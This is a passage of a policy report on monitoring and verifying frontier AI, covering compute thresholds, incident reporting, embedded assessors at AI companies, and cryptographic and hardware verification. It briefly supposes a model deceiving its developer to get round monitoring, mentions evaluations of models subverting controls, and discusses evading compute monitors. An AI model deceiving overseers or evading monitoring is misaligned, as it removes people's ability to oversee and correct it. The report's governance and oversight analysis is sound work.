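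Some laws also require developers to report their models. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after it becomes clear that the model will. This gives the Commission a list of large models on the European market, but not those elsewhere.

A monitor can use a data centre's electricity draw to estimate roughly how long it would take to pass a computing threshold. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site holds about 67,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ a day and could pass a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 43 days. If the chips are twice or half as fast as assumed, the estimate becomes 22 or 87 days, respectively.

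The estimate is good enough to show which countries and companies could train a frontier model, but not whether they are doing so, because the same chips can serve chatbot users or forecast the weather. A developer could also split a training run between several smaller sites. Quarterly figures are frequent enough to track construction, which takes many months, but a training run could begin and end between two updates. To learn about a run in time, governments would need advance notice, as in the reporting scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes.

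### Whether countries apply agreed rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a catalogue of international initiatives, lists none on compliance mechanisms. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen drew on expert workshops from 2023 to propose a neutral technical organisation that would continuously assess which laws, practices and standards were gaining acceptance. They thought it could start without a treaty, and that only a body with enforcement powers would need one.

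Countries have agreed on few rules, so there is little to monitor yet. A small secretariat could still ask each signatory of the Paris Declaration whether it has named an authority to set safety standards, how many test results it has published and in what format. It would learn more from the number of staff who apply national laws and the cases they have opened than from the text of those laws, because a country can copy a good law quickly and never hire an inspector.

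### From self-reporting to inspection

Monitors can collect all of this information in more or less intrusive ways. Further down the table, outsiders get more evidence and the host has less control over what they see.

| Form | Who examines the evidence | What they normally see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The company or government itself | What it chooses, or has a duty, to disclose | Anthropic's risk reports |
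| Peer review | Experts from other governments | Laws, written answers and interviews | Members of the Financial Action Task Force review each other's rules on money laundering |
| Outside audit | A specialist with a fixed task | Documents and answers that bear on the task | SecureBio's review of Anthropic's biological risk assessment |
| Standing access | Outsiders who work inside the organisation | Internal tools, staff and unfinished work | METR's team at Anthropic |
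| Inspection | Officials with a legal right to enter | Sites and records that the host might prefer to withhold | IAEA inspectors at nuclear sites |

Audits can be thorough. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's conclusions, but Anthropic could have redacted or blocked its review. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports these details in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

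Auditing may soon be more common. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January.

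The terms of access matter more than its form. An auditor who can request any document may learn more than a resident assessor who can see only one project. Similarly, a government that reports honestly on itself may reveal more than one that admits inspectors after removing evidence from the site.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months, using its equipment and following its security rules. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic compares the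 arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

The six METR staff members on the team have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. According to 春夏冬, the company withholds some information, including customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. It considers architecture rarely relevant to risk, and dangerous to leak because the assessors also work with its competitors. Other METR employees are not allowed to take part in the team's work. Anthropic encourages its own staff to talk to the assessors as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

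OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

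| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how well safeguards work | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
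| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in categories set in advance, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
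| What readers learn about the limits | How much access METR really had | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm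 something (Mowshowitz).

The restriction on conversations probably does the most damage, because a worried engineer can point out questions that an assessor working from documents has missed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce has at least secured a route for complaints, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because one of the main faults of testing before release was that it missed those models.

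Even when a company permits publication, it can redact much of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a wider right than the October terms describe. It said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate because rivals do respond to signals of progress, as Ding's model predicts. But a foreign government that reads the assessment has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

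Being paid by the companies they examine could also compromise assessors. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend financially on those companies, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for such work because the pooled or public funds it would prefer don't exist (春夏冬). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI except computing and office space. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including how to pay for them, according to EconoTimes.

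These agreements are private contracts that a company can decline to renew, and they cover only two developers, both American. For international monitoring, governments would have to require every frontier developer to give assessors comparable access, and the assessors would need permission to brief foreign safety institutes on findings they could not publish.

### Designing an incident-reporting system

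Embedded assessors observe a few companies closely, while an incident-reporting system gathers less detail from many more. The system's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident, how to rate it, how quickly to report it and to whom, who else may read the report, and how to protect the person who makes it.

Three texts define incidents differently. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) is a voluntary form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory for those who use it. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction harms people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by actual harm,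 and the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and focuses on catastrophe and loss of control.

The same event can therefore be urgent under one text and invisible under another:

| Event | OECD | EU code of practice | California |
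|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and nobody is hurt | Probably a hazard | Report within 5 days | No report, because theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| In ordinary internal use, a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, showing a much greater risk of catastrophe, and nobody is hurt | Hazard | No report unless it also causes a listed harm or security breach | Report within 15 days |
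| A chatbot's advice leads to one user's death | Serious incident | Report within 10 days | Usually no report, because one death is far below the law's level for catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model |

Adding up the reports would give two incidents in Europe and one in California, with no overlap. Governments could fix this without agreeing on a definition. If every report used the same few fields, such as the type of system, the actual harm, the possible harm and the safeguard that failed, each authority could sort the reports by its own rules.

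A severity scale should record actual and possible harm separately. If staff stop an agent minutes before it releases customers' medical files, no harm occurs, and a scale based on actual harm alone would put the event at the bottom. Near misses are also more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so studying them is the least harmful way to learn what causes disasters. But requiring reports of every near miss would bring in trivial ones, which is a reason to require reports only of near misses that got past at least one safeguard.

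A short deadline produces early but unreliable reports. The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, when the developer must tell an authority that can respond. With a sensible international form, developers would report a few facts at once and give a full account later, and they would not be penalised for an honest but wrong first guess about the cause.

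In Europe the reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In California they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. The OECD framework has no mandatory recipient, and the OECD's incident monitor relies on news stories, so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. Wallach and colleagues complained after their 2023 workshops that no comprehensive international registry existed, and these reporting duties do not create one. If a company reports a fault in California that may also affect a hospital in Nairobi using the same model, neither law ensures that the hospital finds out.

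Companies report more candidly if competitors and people who might sue them can't read their reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. An annual summary is too slow to warn other developers about a shared flaw. The agency that receives the reports should be able to send out a short alert within days, naming the flaw and the remedy but not the company.

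The people who notice an incident often have the most to lose from reporting it. California forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law gives weaker protection to an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger. The EU's whistleblower rules protect a wider range of workers when they report breaches of the AI Act, but an incident may not involve a breach.

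### What monitoring does for AI's benefits

Monitoring is usually used to detect danger, but the same methods can show who lacks access to AI. People in a country may have access to a chatbot while its hospitals can't afford a medical AI tool, so total user numbers reveal little about access there. A more useful record would show which AI services people in each country can buy, what those services cost relative to local incomes, and how much computing power local researchers can use. Donors could then see whether cheaper connections or more chips would do more to help.

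Records of how AI systems perform in different languages would fill another gap. A developer may test a medical assistant in English and sell it in 60 countries. If clinics reported errors in a common format, a health ministry could check how the assistant had performed elsewhere before buying it for patients who speak Tigrinya. Wallach and colleagues point out that many states can't review AI systems in depth themselves, and propose that an international body tell them which tools have passed tests and what problems other countries have had.

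Early warning can also keep a useful system running. Suppose 200 hospitals use a tool to decide which patients need urgent care, and an update makes it misread symptoms in a language that 12 of them use. If reports were sorted by language and version, a regulator could restore the old version in those 12 hospitals and let the other 188 keep using the update. Without that detail, a regulator who heard of several deaths would probably suspend the tool everywhere. This only works if the monitor counts successful uses as well as failures, because a widely used tool may produce more reports than a worse one that few hospitals use.

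### Secrecy, false alarms and surveillance

Giving evaluators access without publishing their findings may not build much shared knowledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could test. If evaluators reach their verdicts privately, other researchers cannot improve on the methods. METR's redacted assessment supports this point. Still, somebody has to see the evidence before better methods can develop, and waiting for those methods before granting access would leave companies as the only judges of the evidence. The better remedy is to publish more and delay details that would mainly help a competitor.

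False alarms are common when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 unusual events at AI companies are dangerous, and that a screening system flags 90 per cent of the dangerous events and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous events and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms will be real. A government that acted on every alarm would soon stop trusting the system. If an independent second check confirmed 90 per cent of the flagged dangerous events and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the flagged harmless ones, about 62 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. The second check would miss about one more dangerous event, so monitors should keep the discarded reports and look for patterns in them.

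Monitoring can also turn into surveillance. To detect misuse, companies examine what people ask their models, including questions that reveal medical worries, business plans and political opinions. A government with access to those records could use them to find its critics. International monitors rarely need the records themselves. A company can count attempts at misuse and share the totals, while outside assessors can use invented cases to test whether its detection works. Anthropic withheld customer data from METR, which suggests that assessors can do serious work without it. Compute registers pose a smaller risk if they list only the largest users, such as those renting 60,000 chips, because few of these are private individuals.

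The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If so, a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that models are behaving better or that overseers are missing more incidents. Monitors will therefore need to measure how well detection works as regularly as they count incidents.

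## Verifying what states and companies declare

A government that restrains its own AI programme because a rival has promised to do the same needs a promise precise enough to check and evidence that the rival is complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims. It also discusses three complementary ways of checking those claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

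### From a broad aim to a checkable claim

No government could verify the aim of "no unsafe training", though many could endorse it. Governments may disagree about what is unsafe, and "no" covers every computer in a country. Negotiators can narrow the aim by first replacing "unsafe" with something measurable, such as training that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP or produces a model that fails an agreed test. Each company then declares where its large data centres are, which chips they hold, when it trained each model and how the model scored on the test.

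A state or company might claim that between 1 March and 29 May, the 10,000 chips at a named data centre did less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and that the only model they produced scored below the limit on version 2 of the biology test. A verifier can look for evidence on each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | What the company declares | Evidence that could confirm or contradict it |
|---|---|---|
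| Site | Address and owner | Satellite images, building permits, a visit |
| Chips | Type and serial number of each | The manufacturer's sales records, a random check of the racks |
| Dates | Start and end of the run | Power readings, network records |
| Amount | Total FLOP of training | A calculation from the chips, dates and rate of use |
| Test | Model, protocol and score | A repeat of the test by an outsider |

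Narrowing the claim makes it easier to check but leaves out part of the original aim, such as the dangers of smaller models and activity at other data centres.

Some rules are hard to narrow to something a verifier can check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists rules that the United States and China might agree on, including a duty to report AI systems and a duty to keep a model's written reasoning monitorable. A verifier could check the first duty by comparing the reported systems with those in use. To check the second, the two governments would first have to agree on a test of whether reasoning is monitorable, which researchers still dispute. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes training compute as the most straightforward thing to limit, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could oblige their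 owners to produce logs.

### An account of computing power

To estimate the compute in a training run, multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run uses (its utilisation) and the time in seconds. For 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, used at 40 per cent for 90 days, the sum is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

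That is about three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a third of California's 10²⁶. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this model would not bring it under California's law.

A verifier rarely knows the inputs exactly. The table shows how errors widen the answer.

| What the verifier knows | Lowest total (10²⁵ FLOP) | Highest total (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
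| Chip count to within 10 per cent, utilisation exactly | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Chip count exactly, utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Chip count to within 10 per cent, utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Chip count to within a factor of two, utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent | 0.8 | 9.3 |

The uncertainty affects a legal question only in the last row, where the verifier can no longer tell whether the run passed the European threshold. Utilisation is a bigger problem for the verifier than the chip count. An error of ten percentage points is a quarter of the 40 per cent in the example, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can see how heavily they are used.

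A verifier who knows nothing about utilisation can still calculate the most computation a site could have done. At top speed, 10,000 chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so they could not have passed 10²⁶. The same is true of any site with fewer than about 12,860 chips over that period. Verifiers can therefore settle some claims by counting chips and establishing dates, without reading logs. However, the agreement would have to specify which top speed to use, because many chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers.

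A limit on how companies use their compute requires more detailed records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company first log every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours (hours of use of an AI chip), chip type, user and model, and then publish the share of compute that goes to each kind of work. In the paper's illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66 per cent of compute without a limit. With a limit, it takes 20 per cent, and 51 per cent serves customers.

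In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants outside auditors to check companies' disclosures of how they allocate compute. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That figure comes from reasoning about the design, and the error could be larger in a trial. The auditors would also need a firm definition of capabilities research, because disagreement over what counts could change the total by more than 6 per cent.

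Other parties' records make these logs harder to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud companies and banks, both of which are intermediaries between a regulated activity and the people who carry it out. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide a separate record of the hours they were used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests cryptographic techniques that would make audit trails hard to falsify.

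### Three ways of checking

The three approaches Shih and colleagues discuss differ in what a verifier examines and whom both sides have to trust. The table's entries draw on technical work about each approach.

| | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | Documents, staff, models and test procedures | A mathematical proof about a computation | Readings from power cables, networks and chips |
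| Whom or what both sides must trust | The inspectors, and the host's willingness to show them everything relevant | The cryptography and the software that checks it | The people who build, install and guard the instruments |
| What the verifier learns | Potentially a lot, within agreed limits | Little beyond the truth of the statement | Patterns of activity, but not necessarily the content |
| Maturity in late 2026 | In use within countries | A working prototype for a model's answers; more research needed for large training runs | Experiments and designs |

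#### Oversight

An auditor and the company first agree which claims to check. The auditor then reads documents, interviews staff, repeats some of the tests and reports how well the evidence supports each claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what auditors can conclude from different audits. Level 1 would be the baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Reaching those levels would require many more auditors, oversight of the auditors and clear rules on liability.

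California's frontier AI law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

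Trust is harder to establish across borders, since a Chinese official may not believe an audit by an American nonprofit. An agreement between the two countries would need inspectors whom both accept, perhaps in joint teams. The inspectors would also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without them, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

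#### Proof

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in inspectors. A developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. If anyone changed the weights, the string would no longer match. When the model answers a question, the developer's computers also produce a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from running the committed model on that question. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

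*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three things that a proof can certify. A proof of inference covers a model's output. A proof of training covers every step in which the developer adjusts the weights, and software can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. A proof about a property of training can show, for example, that the model the developer committed to performs as well as claimed on inputs that an auditor chose. This third kind leaves out most of the arithmetic, and the computation it requires does not grow with the length of training. It would suit an agreement based on tests, since the auditor could choose the inputs after the developer had committed to the model.

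The main obstacle has been computing time. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described zero-knowledge methods for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated these methods as needing more research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them.

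Then, on 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it multiplies the cost by 70 to 95. Measurements on different models and hardware are hard to compare, but this looks like a large improvement in less than a year.

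Proving every answer would still be too expensive for most services, but proving a sample can be enough. At 80 times the normal cost, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 8 per cent to the total cost. If one answer in a hundred came from the wrong model and a verifier demanded proofs for 500 randomly chosen answers, the chance of catching at least one false answer would be over 99 per cent. The provider would have to record all its answers before learning which ones the verifier had picked.

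A proof of inference shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the model is safe or what the company's other chips were doing. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) explains that checking that monitored chips run only permitted models could support a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the easier task. The warning is sensible because governments may be more willing to accept a limit on training than a ban.

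#### Infrastructure

A verifier can also collect evidence from the hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current flowing into an AI chip shows what the chip is doing. The test used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running a model. Software learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and running models) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

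The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a monitor on each of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Requiring several simultaneous alarms would remove most of these, because a real training run would set off many monitors at once. Only a trial at a large site can show how well that works. The method also depends on the permitted work being recorded honestly. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, and a corrupt one can make the monitor miss hidden training, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

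*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips. A verifier could later ask for one declared piece of work, rerun part of it in a secure room and see whether the fingerprints match. The two sides would not need to trust the same chip, which matters because leading AI chips are American designs and China may suspect that they contain hidden functions. The method provides raw evidence about declared clusters and is not meant to find undeclared ones.

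### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Developers and states have good reasons to hide the evidence that verifiers need. A competitor could use a company's training methods, a thief could run its stolen weights, and an army will not want foreign inspectors near its computers. If checking a rule would expose too much, states may drop the rule. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

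Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is valid, without revealing the data. In the compute example, both governments would first inspect a program that adds up training compute and compares the total with the limit. The company would cryptographically commit to its logs, run the program and share the result with a proof. The rival would learn only that the total was below 10²⁶ FLOP, not the exact figure, which could show how close the two sides were. In some models of AI races, knowing this leads rivals to cut safety.

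Confidential computing is further along. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the chip's operator can't see into, and signs a statement of what it ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this is already possible on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work, using features of some recent Nvidia chips. The most sensitive work would need serious investment in data-centre security. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Designs based on network fingerprints are meant to avoid this requirement.

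An agreement can also limit exposure by specifying which rooms inspectors may enter, which instruments they may bring and what data they may take out. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests having an AI system read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contains prohibited research. Inspectors would then need to verify that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had manipulated the system.

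None of these methods can show on its own that the original records are complete. Even a flawless proof about a log does not cover a chip that the log omits. The three approaches therefore work better together. A power meter can show whether the log covers all the activity at a site, and a cryptographic proof can then confirm the total without exposing the log's contents.

Each side also needs to trust the tools, so neither should develop them alone. Shih and colleagues discuss research that both countries could trust. The basic ideas have support on both sides. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours tests that third parties can repeat and records that show any tampering. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access, according to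 *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Governments have been slower. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel sets no verifiable limits, but IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Some company staff want the same capability. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

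### Whether AI can be verified

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. They add that AI is digital, advances in small laboratories and changes faster than diplomats negotiate. How much these difficulties matter depends on the claim being verified.

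#### Large data centres

The objection is weakest for large data centres, which are physical and hard to hide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. The report estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

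*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that an agreement must cover every place with enough computing capacity to break it. It divides the task into three problems: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. It then compares eight proposals. Four are designs for agreements with compute thresholds, including one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China. The other four, including the Oxford report, focus on verification. The table lists some of the measures they contain.

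| Measure | Proposals that include it | Sub-problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 of 8 | Monitored chips |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | New chips |
| Inspections at short notice | 6 | Monitored chips |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | New chips |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Hidden chips |
| Reports on compute use | 5 | New chips |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 | Hidden chips |
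| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Hidden chips |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 | Monitored chips |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 | Monitored chips |

Familiar tools appear in the eight proposals more often than new ones, so an agreement could begin with inspectors and registers and add cryptographic proofs later. Some of the proposals share an author, so their overlap is weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be. Two of the eight include no measure for finding hidden chips.

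New chips are the easiest to track. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. For chips already in monitored sites, inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider both sub-problems technically solvable. They do not assess legal, commercial or political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and these may be harder to solve.

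#### Small sites

Finding undeclared chips becomes much harder as sites shrink. A facility with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large, recognisable cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

The next table combines those sizes with the assumptions in the compute account (10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation). Its thresholds are the levels above which the four proposed agreements would ban training: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

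| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP looks verifiable on these figures, because anyone who broke it within a year would need a site that is hard to hide. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to verify, because a site that satellites would probably miss could reach that limit in a month. Scher and colleagues propose the lower limit and would also gather existing chips into monitored facilities, so their agreement depends on accounting for chips as well as detecting sites.

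That accounting is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smaller companies are probably putting most of those to ordinary use, but a million chips is still a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

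The 10-megawatt boundary is based on one open study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who tries to hide a site could make it difficult to rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Detection can deter cheating without being certain, as the compliance inequality showed. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which would push negotiators towards lower thresholds that are harder to verify.

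#### Research and algorithms

If only compute is limited, better algorithms can still produce more capable models. Some proposals would therefore restrict research too, but Scher explains that compliance would be hard to check. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100-class chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The 10,000 chips in the compute account could do that much computation in about four minutes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

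Several factors make verification easier. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually have to test its ideas with more compute, which would make it easier to notice. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could know where most of them work. Making the research illegal would also drive away investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

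AI systems that do research are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. A government may find it easier to justify constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist, but automating research probably makes verification harder overall, because the shortage of human experts is one of the few physical limits on such research.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, ranked roughly by how promising they are:

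| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared organisations whose work is close to the prohibited research | 12 | AI-assisted review of code |
| The use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods |
| The spread of AI systems, algorithms and data | 3 | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research |

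Financial rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another mechanism would require at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that their organisation is doing no prohibited work, so that a false statement would require several people to lie.

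Other items on the list are less attractive. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and a government could use stings and surveillance of researchers against its critics. Inspectors who reviewed papers before publication could slow the open exchange of safety findings that shared research depends on. Scher acknowledges that some of the mechanisms may prove undesirable. Whistleblower channels, audits and record-keeping are better starting points because countries already use them and they intrude less on people outside the industry.

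#### The behaviour of models

Fujimoto and Benz are most persuasive about how models will behave. Research on models' inner workings cannot yet establish this, so a verifier who confirms a test score still cannot guarantee that the model will never deceive its users or escape control.

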